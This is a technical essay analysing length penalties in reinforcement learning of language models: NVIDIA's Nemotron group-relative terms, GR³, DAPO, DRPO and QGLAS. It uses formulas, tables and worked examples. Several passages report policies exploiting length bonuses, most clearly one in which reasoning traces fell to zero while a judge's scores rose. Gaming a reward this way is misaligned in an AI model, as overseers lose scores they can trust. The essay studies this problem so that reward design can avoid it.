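One of the two reasons *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives for the design is that a length penalty relative to the group avoids a bias against inherently complex problems. This is true of comparisons between prompts, since a proof that needs 8,000 tokens is not penalised for being longer than a response to a prompt that needs only 500. GRPO would already prevent most of that bias, because it compares responses only within a group. The normalisation adds a limit on the size of the penalty. With a fixed penalty per token, length penalties would differ ten times as much in a group whose traces differ by 7,000 tokens as in one whose traces differ by 700, and on hard prompts they could outweigh the quality scores. NVIDIA's formula caps the difference at half a point for traces and half a point for answers.

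But the longest trace always loses half a point relative to the shortest, however close their lengths are. If the four traces had 1,070, 1,030, 1,010 and 1,000 tokens, and the answers were again a tenth as long, every adjustment in the table would be the same. Response A would fall below the average for being 7 per cent longer than the worst response. Each extra token of reasoning would reduce the reward a hundred times as much as in the original group, although it would matter no more to the user or the computing bill. Setting a minimum for the denominator, such as a fifth of the group's average length, would make the penalty fade out when lengths are nearly equal.

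The formula also does not protect a long response when the other responses to the same hard prompt are short. If a problem takes 8,000 tokens to solve properly and the other responses stop before solving it, the length term penalizes the good solution. The group contains evidence that longer reasoning helps on this prompt, but the length term does not use it.

The other reason is that only high-quality responses earn the conciseness bonuses, which should keep the policy from learning to write short but poor answers. This restriction doesn't cover the length adjustment, which applies to every response. In the example, it raises D, the worst of the four, by 0.39 points and lowers the best by 0.61. D stays well below the mean because its quality is so low, but a response closer to the mean could move above it. If C's quality were 3.4 and A's 4.2, C would start below the mean of 3.5 and end above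 it at 3.65.

The gate also tends to be inactive where it would be most useful. If quality were unrelated to length, the shortest trace would be among the best four of 16 in a quarter of the groups. On prompts where longer reasoning gives better answers, the shortest trace will pass less often, and nearly all of the length effect will come from the ungated adjustment. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the whole length term only to responses whose quality advantage is already positive.

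### What supports the 30 per cent

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 per cent without a loss of accuracy, but this result comes from a single training run. In its account of the method, NVIDIA does not compare that run with one without the length term, report how much of the reduction came from reasoning traces and how much from answers, or name the benchmarks on which accuracy held. The finished model did well on several benchmarks, scoring 89.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME without tools and 67.7 per cent on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests. These scores reflect all of its training, most of which had nothing to do with length control.

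The claim is still plausible. Responses had grown longer under the base reward alone, so the length term probably caused the reversal, and on everyday prompts a 30 per cent cut may have removed mostly repetition. It is less clear that the policy kept everything useful. Testing this would require two runs from the same starting model, one with the length coefficients set to zero, and comparing them on chat and hard mathematics.

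*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reused the length adjustment and the gated bonus without providing such a test, but it changed the comparisons. The judge compares all 120 pairs among the 16 responses, so each response's base reward averages 15 scores instead of two. If the errors in those scores were independent, the random error in the average would be about 2.7 times smaller. The gate would then select the best responses more reliably, and random error would push fewer good responses below the mean. This would not help Response A, because its quality score is already correct and the length term alone reverses its sign.

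According to the paper, the two mechanisms effectively limited the growth in tokens. But its preference training lasted only about 30 steps, capped responses at 16,000 tokens, and penalized drift from the starting model. All three restrict how much length can change, and their effects are confounded with those of the length term. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also reports that, in other stages of training, reinforcement learning with verifiers often shortened reasoning traces, which could harm mathematical reasoning.

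Results from two later NVIDIA models suggest that stronger length control has a downside. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small model for voice assistants and game characters, whose traces and answers both grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning. NVIDIA raised the group-relative length penalties on both in the preference training. In the other training tasks, it stopped excluding responses that hit the length limit, so that hitting the limit counted against a response. These changes controlled the growth, but accuracy improved when NVIDIA alternately tightened and loosened them during training, which suggests that constant strong pressure had lowered it. The finished model had a higher average score over 21 benchmarks than the model it started from and used fewer tokens, although that comparison again reflects all of its training, not just the length control.

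The other case, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), deliberately trades some accuracy for shorter reasoning. A larger model has a medium-effort mode that users can choose. About 4 per cent of the prompts in reinforcement learning used this mode, and their rewards were adjusted for length. The model had also been trained on examples of another model's low-effort reasoning. The mode uses about 55 per cent fewer tokens than the regular one, and its accuracy is roughly 9 per cent lower. The reduction in tokens carried over to tasks outside the mathematics, science and programming prompts that had the adjusted rewards.

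It is also unclear when in training to apply length pressure. Moonshot turned its penalty on late because it slowed early learning, but the results of *Implicit Compression Regularization* suggest that a preference for brevity does the least harm early on. NVIDIA's alternation does not settle the question because it changed several measures at once.

### Traces that shrank to nothing

The clearest evidence of what a length term can do comes from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), which describes adapting Nemotron 3 Nano's base model to eight Indian languages for the company Gnani.AI. In an experimental branch that the company did not release, Raj and colleagues trained the policy against a generative judge that compared 16 responses per prompt around a ring. As at NVIDIA, the judge could not see the reasoning traces, and their length drifted.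 The team tried three ways of controlling the drift.

| Length term | Effect on reasoning traces | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the shortest trace | Average fell from 6,020 characters to zero | Judge's score improved |
| Two-sided ramp around a target length | 60 per cent shorter | Lost more than 25 points on AIME |
| Penalty only above a generous budget | No pull towards a particular length | Judge's score preserved |

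The first result follows from the bonus being relative. The shortest trace in every group earns the full bonus, whether the group averages 6,000 characters or 60. Each update makes short traces more common, so the next group is shorter, but the pressure to shorten remains as strong as before. It ends only when further shortening loses more reward for quality than it gains from the bonus, or when there is nothing left to cut. Here the judge's scores rose while the reasoning disappeared, so they neither countered the pressure nor revealed the problem. The pairwise brevity reward in *Think When You Need* also shrank traces almost to nothing on everyday instructions.

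NVIDIA's formula has the same property. Its weights depend only on where a trace's length falls between the shortest and the longest in the group, so halving every trace leaves them unchanged. The quality gate would not necessarily stop a collapse either. If reasoning makes no difference to the judge's scores, the shortest trace still passes the gate in about a quarter of the groups, and training favours less reasoning each time. Raj and colleagues do not mention a quality condition on their bonus, so their result does not directly test NVIDIA's version, but it shows that a judge's score on open-ended prompts is a poor check on whether a policy can still reason.

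The two-sided ramp was meant to prevent the collapse by giving the policy a target length. The traces no longer vanished, but their length moved towards the target even on problems that needed longer reasoning. Competition mathematics takes far longer reasoning than most of the prompts that a chat judge scores, and a change in reasoning length learned on one kind of prompt can spread to the other, as Wu and colleagues found for reasoning that grew longer. The policy's AIME score fell by more than 25 points, a very large drop, though the judge may still have scored its answers highly.

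Raj and colleagues concluded that a policy will pursue any bonus for an extreme value of something it can easily control, and that it will pursue a two-sided target in the same way. They therefore adopted a penalty that has no effect below the budget. A policy that stays within the budget gains nothing by reasoning less, and the winning response depends only on the judge's scores. With this branch's judge training, the model gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 2.7 on mathematics overall. They do not report how much the traces shortened under the third design.

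Their length term covered only the trace, so it could not stop the answers from getting longer. When asked to extract a phrase from a text, the earlier model returned only the phrase, while the judge-trained model put it in a sentence, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. Scores for overlap with the reference answer fell by 24 to 38 points, although the answers contained the correct phrase about as often as before. A separate length term for answers, like NVIDIA's, would at least have favored the bare phrase in groups where the policy still produced one.

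### Penalties that begin at a budget

A one-sided penalty applies only above a token budget, so it limits length without minimising it. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, all four traces in the example would go unpenalised and A would keep its advantage of +0.93. But the penalty would not discourage a policy from using 8,000 tokens on a question that needs 1,000, and traces can still grow towards the budget if longer reasoning helps slightly. This design suits a developer who mainly wants to prevent runaway traces, but does little for one who wants quick replies to simple requests.

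A penalty for exceeding a fixed token budget can also make a good response's advantage negative. If the limit were 6,000 tokens, only A would be penalized, and a penalty of more than 0.67 points would put it below the group's mean. Because the limit is absolute, this reversal would be more likely on a hard prompt than on an easy one.

Mehta and Chen (2026), of the data company Surge AI, combine a budget with a quality condition in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They trained the model on expert-written requests, each with a list of criteria that a judge checks. A response loses reward for length only if its reward is at or below the group's mean and it is longer than 32,768 tokens. The penalty grows over the next 16,384 tokens to a maximum of 0.25. An above-average response like A is exempt at any length, so the penalty cannot turn its advantage negative.

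This rule discourages long failures but not long successes. GRPO, by contrast, averages over each response's own tokens, which weakens the penalty for long failures. To shorten successful responses too, Mehta and Chen added a small group-relative length term late in the run. The trained model improved by 4.5 to 8.3 points on four instruction-following benchmarks, but they did not test the length terms separately. The late term also makes it possible again for a long, good response to lose to a shorter one.

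## Multiplying the reward by a length factor

A length term added to the reward can raise the reward of even a bad response, as it did for the worst of the four responses above. Li and colleagues argue that this lets the policy make up for a worse answer by writing a shorter one. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³, ICML 2026), multiplies the quality reward by a factor that falls with length, so a response with a quality reward of zero gains nothing from being short.

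### Additive penalties with a verifier

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for the number of tokens requested in the prompt. With a target of $T^*$ tokens, a response of $T$ tokens earns

$$r = c - \alpha\,|T^* - T|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A wrong answer of exactly the right length gets 0, which beats a correct answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. That rarely happens with targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. But when every response in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in how closely each response matches the target. Rewarding length by itself is easier to defend here than elsewhere, because the prompt asked for it. On mathematics, average lengths came within about 3 per cent of the target, and accuracy was about one point lower than with similar training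 without length control.

*DAPO* (2025) gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, then adds a penalty for overlong responses:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - T}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < T \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \text{if } T > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer that ends at the upper limit gets a reward of 0, while a short wrong one gets −1, so a wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one by being short. The penalty can still make a correct answer's advantage negative. If 14 of 16 responses are short and correct, one is short and wrong, and the last is correct but ends at the limit, the mean reward is 0.81. The last response's reward of 0 is below that mean, so training makes the response less likely.

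Adding this penalty raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38 to 41 per cent. In an earlier step, leaving truncated responses out of the loss had raised it from 30 to 36 per cent. *DAPO* attributes the earlier gain to less noise in the reward, since penalizing every truncated response also penalizes sound reasoning that exceeded the length limit.

### Rewards that only correct answers can earn

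*ThinkPrune* (2025) cuts each response off at a limit of $L$ tokens before the verifier reads it. A response that runs over has no final answer to check and earns nothing:

$$r = c\cdot\mathbf{1}[T \le L]$$

A hard token limit already multiplies the reward by a length factor, which drops from 1 to 0 at the limit. According to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, *ThinkPrune* lowers the limit in three stages, from 4,096 to 3,072 and then 2,048 tokens.

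Aggarwal and Welleck replaced the sudden drop with a slope in a second version of their reward, for prompts that set a maximum length:

$$r = c\cdot\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(T^* - T) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

A correct answer of exactly the maximum length earns 0.5, while a shorter one earns more and a longer one less. The model trained this way was as accurate as the one without length control, and it sometimes used only half as many tokens as the exact-length version. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model from the Korean company NAVER with both rewards, first for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and then for about 100 with the maximum-length one.

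The factor can depend on something other than length. For its Mellum2 model, the software company JetBrains reduced the reward for correct responses according to how many hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", they contained. It exempted the reasoning mode, where such words are appropriate. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports an average of 0.6 such words per mathematics response near the end of training, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

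Another common design subtracts a length penalty from correct answers only:

$$r = c\,(1 - \gamma T)$$

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies two problems with multiplying the reward by a length factor. First, wrong responses carry no length penalty, so they dilute the group's average penalty. If half the responses are correct, a correct response about as long as the other correct ones still keeps half its penalty after GRPO subtracts the group mean. Second, the strength of the penalty does not match the difficulty of the question.

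RLOO-LP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compared, adapts to the question by using the mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $s_T$ of the lengths of correct responses to the same prompt:

$$r = c\left[1 - \lambda\,\sigma\left(\frac{T - \bar T}{s_T}\right)\right]$$

Li and colleagues object to the division by $s_T$. On an easy question, where all responses have nearly the same length, ten extra tokens can lower the reward as much as 2,000 extra tokens on a hard one. The policy then shortens its answers to easy questions too much. After 800 steps, a model trained this way was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote one line of reasoning and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

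Restricting the length reward to correct answers doesn't guarantee stable training either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a brevity bonus for correct answers, and in some runs added a length term for wrong ones. Of the two runs with only the bonus, one ended at 84.4 per cent accuracy on MATH-500 with responses of 2,255 tokens, and the other collapsed to 59.6 per cent with 591 tokens. All three runs with the added term collapsed. Even with the smallest weight, 0.01, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 65.8 per cent as responses shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901.

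Lee and colleagues conclude that length terms on wrong answers are the main cause of collapse. Their evidence is thin, because they ran each weight only once and half the runs without the term collapsed too. Their explanation also depends on the term penalising long wrong answers, but the formula they print penalises short ones. The collapse without the term is more informative, because it shows that multiplying correctness by a length factor does not by itself prevent collapse. Apart from a format reward, the reward in that run was $c\,[1 + 0.3(1 - T/L)]$.

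Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the form of the penalty matters less than the rest of the training algorithm. With simple truncation, all 16 responses in a group earned zero on nearly half the prompts at the start of training. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40 per cent of prompts, mostly easy ones, and the policy settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. They discarded both kinds of group, normalised advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, and let the probability of rare tokens rise further in each update. With these changes, truncation shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by more than 70 per cent without reducing its accuracy, and more elaborate penalties only traded accuracy against length.

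### From a gate to a factor

With a judge's graded scores, a gate needs an arbitrary threshold. A response just above the threshold pays for its length, while a slightly worse one pays nothing. GR³ has no threshold. If a response has quality reward $R_i$ and $T_i$ tokens, and the average length in its group is $\bar T$, its new reward is

$$\hat R_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,T_i/\bar T}$$

Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.33$ for mathematics. At this value, a response of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward, a response half as long keeps 86 per cent, and one twice as long keeps 60 per cent.

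The table applies this formula to the four responses from the previous section, with quality scores rescaled from the judge's 1-to-5 scale to 0-to-1. The last column shows a gated alternative, which subtracts the share of reward that GR³ would remove (0.41 for A), but only from responses with quality above 0.6.

| Response | Quality | Length relative to mean | Factor | GR³ reward | GR³ advantage | Gated reward |
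|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 2.13 | 0.59 | 0.44 | −0.41 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.74 | 0.52 | +0.67 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.55 | +1.16 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.37 | −1.42 | 0.40 |

Under the gate, D earns more than A because its quality is too low to trigger the penalty. Li and colleagues trained chat policies with gates of this kind at several thresholds. All of them earned lower rewards for quality than a policy trained with ordinary GRPO, and wrote shorter responses than the starting model usually did. This result applies to gates that impose a penalty, since a gate that grants a bonus, like NVIDIA's, cannot lower the reward of a response that passes it.

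GR³ keeps D in last place but also puts A, the best response, below the group's mean of 0.47. With quality alone, A had an advantage of +0.93.

### How length enters the advantage

Two propositions by Li and colleagues compare adding with multiplying. If $S_i$ is a length score that is higher for shorter responses and $\mu$ stands for a group average, an additive reward $R_i + \lambda S_i$ differs from the group's mean by

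$$(R_i - \mu_R) + \lambda\,(S_i - \mu_S)$$

The second part does not depend on quality, so a bad response gains as much from being short as a good one does. For the product $R_i S_i$, the difference can be written as

$$R_i\,(S_i - \mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R_i - \mu_R) - \operatorname{Cov}(R,S)$$

The length difference is now multiplied by the response's own quality. When the reward is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to a correctness gate. When rewards are graded, the gate is soft, so length has little effect for poor responses and its full effect for excellent ones.

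However, the soft gate penalises length most in the best responses. In the example, the first part lowers A's reward by 0.14 because A is long, while the second raises it by only 0.10 for A's quality. (The covariance adds 0.01 to every response.) Unless the reward is zero, the policy can also still make up for lower quality with brevity, as C does when it overtakes A. A response of half the average length can be 12 per cent worse than one of average length and earn the same reward.

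To limit such reversals, Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ with a calibration rule. They imagine a response that has the highest quality reward in its group and exactly average length, and require its new reward to be at least the group's mean:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \mu_{\hat R}$$

A short calibration phase at the start of training measures how often groups meet this condition for different values of $\alpha$. The rule then selects the largest value for which nearly all groups, for example 99.9 per cent, meet it.

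The group in the table meets the condition, since 0.75/1.33 is 0.56 and the mean is 0.47. But the condition protects a hypothetical response of average length, and A is more than twice as long as the average. $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.22 to keep A above the mean, and below 0.07 to keep it first.

Li and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would keep every top-scoring response above the mean reward, but rejected it as impossible when most of a group has the top score. If 15 of 16 responses are correct and nearly all have similar lengths, $\alpha = 0.33$ gives a correct response a negative advantage once it is about 27 per cent longer than average. They say that no coefficient is small enough to avoid this, but that is strictly true only when all 16 responses are correct. If even one is wrong, a small enough $\alpha$ would keep all the correct ones above the mean reward,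 though it might hardly shorten the responses.

When all the responses in a group are correct, the calibration condition fails unless their lengths are identical. GR³ discards these groups. They are also the groups in which the policy could learn only from length, and they led to overly short responses in the *DLER* experiments.

### Results in mathematics, programming and chat

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 responses per prompt and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The table compares the resulting model with ordinary GRPO and the published *DLER* model of the same size. It shows accuracy in per cent, with average tokens in brackets.

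| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4 (13,213) | 39.4 (14,032) | 89.8 (6,385) | 92.1 (3,994) |
| GRPO | 57.1 (11,079) | 44.7 (12,540) | 90.3 (7,256) | 92.1 (5,006) |
| GR³ | 60.1 (7,923) | 46.9 (8,582) | 93.0 (3,090) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| *DLER* | 49.5 (3,272) | 35.6 (3,288) | 91.4 (2,255) | 93.2 (1,650) |

GR³ was more accurate than GRPO on all four benchmarks and used 28 to 65 per cent fewer tokens. The three-point gap on AIME equals about one of the competition's 30 problems. In programming, GR³ again shortened responses considerably, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 on LiveCodeBench, slightly below its 42.4 with GRPO.

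The comparison with *DLER* is less informative because the *DLER* model used less than half as many tokens on AIME as the GR³ model. It doesn't show which method would be more accurate at the same length, or whether GR³ would still have an advantage if both used the *DLER* changes to the training algorithm.

The chat experiments used Qwen3 models in their non-reasoning mode and a conventional reward model as the judge. The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

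| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GRPO doubled the length of both models' Arena-Hard responses. For the smaller model, it raised the uncorrected score by 19 points but lowered the length-controlled one by 6. GR³ reached the same Arena-Hard score with 42 per cent fewer tokens, so most of the extra text was not needed for that score. The drop in the length-controlled score alone would not prove that the extra text was padding, since length control can also remove credit for useful detail. With the larger model, GR³ scored higher than GRPO on both benchmarks, and its responses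 were about as long as before training.

The coefficient in these chat runs was only 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than in mathematics. Such a weak penalty probably worked because Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response from each response's score and pass the result through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which flattens out near 1. If a response is two points ahead of the reference, another point raises its reward by 0.072, but if it is seven points ahead, another point adds only 0.0006. Doubling a response from average length lowers its reward by about 0.0013 in both cases. Length therefore hardly matters until the policy is far ahead of the reference, when it begins to outweigh small gains in score. This would explain why responses first grew during training and later became shorter.

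### Why shorter responses might also be better

Li and colleagues suggest that GR³ outperforms GRPO because its shorter traces direct more of the learning signal to the decisive steps. In a long, repetitive trace, most of the reinforcement goes to tokens that contributed little.

They illustrate this with two responses to a question about a skater who faces north and turns 2,250 degrees to the right. The GR³ model calculates that this is six full turns plus 90 degrees and answers east. The GRPO model finds the same remainder but keeps rechecking it and never gives a final answer. The example shows that the traces differ, but no experiment tests whether a denser signal caused the higher accuracy. Shorter traces may give the model fewer chances to abandon a right answer, which would fit Nohara and colleagues' finding that individual answers become more scattered when reasoning gets too long.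 GR³ may also have brought more training responses under the limit of 16,384 tokens, so more of them could earn a reward.

Varying $\alpha$ on a 1.5-billion-parameter model provides some further evidence.

| $\alpha$ | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 39.6% | 13,054 |
| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 |
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 |

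Accuracy peaks in the middle, so the harm from a stronger penalty eventually outweighs any benefit of a denser signal. Between 0.33 and 0.50, responses became only 5 per cent shorter, but accuracy fell by 4.7 points. Shorter reasoning alone can hardly explain that drop. Either the results vary a lot between runs, or the stronger penalty lowered accuracy in another way, for example by suppressing more of the long correct responses.

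The calibration rule did less well in an independent test with graded rewards. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* trained Qwen3-4B with GR³ at six strengths $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6, and all six met the condition in at least 99.9 per cent of groups. The policy kept 94.1 per cent of the quality gain from training without length control at $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 45.4 per cent at $\alpha = 0.6$. Choosing the largest value that passed would have lost more than half the gain. The paper also found that GR³ reverses the sign of advantages much more often with graded rewards than with binary ones.

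### Where the scale has its zero

Multiplication works as intended only if rewards are never negative. A factor below 1 moves a negative reward up towards zero, so the longest response, which has the smallest factor, benefits most. If two responses both score −3 and have factors of 0.59 and 0.92, the longer one ends with −1.77 and the shorter one with −2.76. Conventional reward models often give negative scores, which is one reason to pass the scores through a sigmoid before multiplying.

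Even when all rewards are positive, a developer who applies GR³ to a judge's scores has to decide which score should convert to a reward of zero. Adding a constant to every reward in a group has no effect on ordinary GRPO, but it changes the outcome of GR³. The table above converts the judge's scores by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. Dividing by 5 without subtracting 1 also gives values between 0 and 1, but then A, the best response, earns 0.47 and D, the worst, earns 0.48. The further the rewards are shifted above zero, the smaller their proportional differences and the more length affects the ranking.

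Only some comparison-based rewards have a zero point that suits a length factor. Win counts are never negative, and a response with no wins gains nothing by being short. GOPO's evenly spaced advantages run from −2 to +2, so a factor that shrinks with length would weaken the penalty on long responses in the negative half. NVIDIA's ring scores start at 1, but a tie-break can push them as low as −1.5.

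Even when the reward is a win count, the length factor can change which response ranks first. In a group of eight with $\alpha = 0.33$, a response with seven wins and twice the average length scores 4.2, while one with six wins and average length scores 4.5. Li and colleagues used GR³ with verifiers and a conventional reward model, but did not test it on rewards built from rankings.

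## Letting quality set the direction and length only the strength

In the running example, NVIDIA's additive length term and GR³'s multiplicative one both gave Response A, the best of the four, a negative advantage. A sign reversal like this means that training suppresses a response it would have reinforced on quality alone, or reinforces one it would have suppressed. Both methods are meant to protect quality, but some definitions of protecting quality are much stricter than others.

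### Three ways to keep the quality objective intact

The weakest requirement is that a policy trained with a length term should score as well on average, across a set of benchmarks, as one trained on quality alone. It may do worse on some tasks if it does better on others. Because this requirement concerns only the outcome, developers can check it only after training.

A stricter requirement is that the length term never changes the sign of an advantage. Training then reinforces and suppresses the same responses as it would without length control, and length affects only how strongly it does so.

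The strictest requirement is to also preserve the full order of the responses, so that a worse response never gets a higher advantage than a better one. Preserving the order does not guarantee that the signs are preserved. For example, GOPO's evenly spaced ranks give Response C an advantage of −0.67, although its quality is slightly above the group's mean.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) describes a related problem in a small model trained on competition problems without an answer key. A response earned +1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among eight responses, and −1 otherwise. Matching responses could also gain or lose up to 0.05, depending on patterns in the model's confidence, which was far too small an adjustment to rank them below non-matching ones. But when all eight answers matched, these adjustments were the only differences in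 reward, and GRPO scaled them up into a full-strength training signal.

Requirements on signs and order restrict the training signal, and neither guarantees good benchmark scores. How closely they are linked is an empirical question.

### How a bonus affects responses that do not receive it

If a length term $\delta_i$ is part of the reward, GRPO subtracts its mean along with the mean quality reward. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, which does not affect signs, the new advantage is

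$$A'_i = (r_i - \bar r) + (\delta_i - \bar\delta)$$

The advantage of a response with no bonus ($\delta_i = 0$) still falls by the average bonus, $\bar\delta$. If $\bar\delta$ is positive, any such response whose advantage was positive but smaller than $\bar\delta$ now has a negative one. Suppose Response B gets a bonus of 0.5 and the others get none. The group's mean rises from 3.5 to 3.625, and C's advantage falls from +0.1 to −0.025, although C itself has not changed.

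*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a verifier marks three of six responses correct. A length penalty reduces the rewards of the correct responses from 1 to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct response, at 4,000 tokens, still outranks every wrong one. But its reward of 0.20 is below the group's mean of 0.255, so its advantage drops from +1 to −0.17.

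DRPO avoids this by giving up the group-wide mean. It raises the probability of every correct response, with more weight on shorter ones, and lowers the probability of wrong ones, so long correct responses are reinforced less but never suppressed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DRPO shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 77 per cent with a 1.1 per cent loss in performance. The next-best method shortened them by 68 per cent with a 4.3 per cent loss.

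*Think Dense, Not Long* computes one advantage for correctness and another for length, then subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. It compares the lengths of correct responses only with one another and multiplies the length advantage by the share of the group that is correct, so length counts for little on hard questions and fully on easy ones. Compared with training without length control, the method shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 37 per cent on GSM8K and 14 per cent on AIME 2025, with about the same average accuracy over four benchmarks (68.5 per cent against 68.1). The length term does not change the advantages of wrong responses. A long correct response can still get a negative total advantage when nearly the whole group is correct, because its correctness advantage is then close to zero.

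Both methods need a verifier to separate correct responses from wrong ones. Sign reversals are also more likely with a judge's graded scores.

### Measuring sign reversals

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* compared how often GR³ changes the sign of an advantage under graded and binary rewards. The researchers took stored groups of responses from training runs, applied GR³ with $\alpha = 0.3$ to the graded rewards, and counted the advantages that changed sign. They then replaced the graded rewards with 0 or 1 and repeated the calculation on the same responses. They tried four cutoffs, one at the group's mean and three that gave a 1 to the top 25, 50 or 75 per cent of responses.

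| Source of the quality reward | Graded | Binary, average of four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Judge applying a list of criteria | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge giving one overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

A rough calculation shows why the gap is so large. If rewards are binary and half the group succeeds, a successful response must be more than five times the average length before GR³ pushes it below the mean. If rewards are graded, a response that scores 0.60 in a group with a mean of 0.58 falls below the mean once it is about 15 per cent longer than average.

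The binary figure probably understates the problem for real verifiers, because most of the artificial groups contained no more than 75 per cent successes, whereas on easy questions nearly every response is correct. Li and colleagues, who developed GR³, found that the share of top-scoring responses with a positive advantage falls as more of the group reaches the top score, even at $\alpha = 0.05$.

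The differences between the three sources may come from where their scores lie. The reward model's scores passed through a sigmoid centred on the group's median, which spread them around 0.5. If a judge scores most responses between 0.7 and 0.9, the same length factor removes more reward relative to the differences in quality. The groups also came from different training runs, so the three rates are not strictly comparable.

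### How QGLAS works

The same paper, published in September 2026, proposes Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS). It adds the length term after computing the advantages, and only where it cannot change an advantage's sign.

The algorithm begins by computing each advantage $A_i$ from the quality rewards alone. It then selects the set $P$ of responses with a positive advantage and takes their average length, $L_{\text{ref}}$, as a reference. A response in $P$ with length $L_i$ gets a coefficient between 0 and 1:

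$$h_i = \frac{1}{c}\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - L_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\ 0,\ c\right)$$

With $c = 0.5$, the setting in all the experiments, a response 10 per cent shorter than the reference gets 0.2, and one at least 50 per cent shorter gets 1. Responses longer than the reference get 0, as do all responses outside $P$. A short, bad response therefore gets 0 and does not lower the reference length.

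The strength of the bonus depends on two measures of spread. $s_{\text{all}}$ is the distance from the group's 25th percentile of reward to its maximum, and $s_+$ is the distance between the best and worst responses in $P$. The strength is

$$\lambda = s_{\text{all}}\left[\beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\left(1 - \frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)\right]$$

where the ratio $s_+/s_{\text{all}}$ is capped at 1. The main experiments use $\beta_{\min} = 0.3$ and $\beta_{\max} = 0.6$. If the good responses are nearly tied, $s_+$ is small and brevity counts for more. If some are clearly better than others, it counts for less. The final advantage is

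$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda h_i$$

Because the bonus is never negative and goes only to responses whose advantage is already positive, no sign can change.

For the running example's four responses, the reference length is the average of A, B and C, which is 5,133 tokens counting both trace and answer. With the usual interpolation, the 25th percentile of quality is 3.35, so $s_{\text{all}} = 0.65$. The spread among the good responses is $s_+ = 0.4$, which gives $\lambda = 0.27$. As in the paper's experiments, the advantages below are not divided by the standard deviation.

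| Response | Quality | Total tokens | Quality advantage | $h$ | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 8,800 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| B | 3.8 | 4,400 | +0.30 | 0.29 | +0.38 |
| C | 3.6 | 2,200 | +0.10 | 1 | +0.37 |
| D | 2.6 | 1,100 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

Response A keeps its full advantage, and D gains nothing from being the shortest. C's reinforcement almost quadruples, to the same level as B's.

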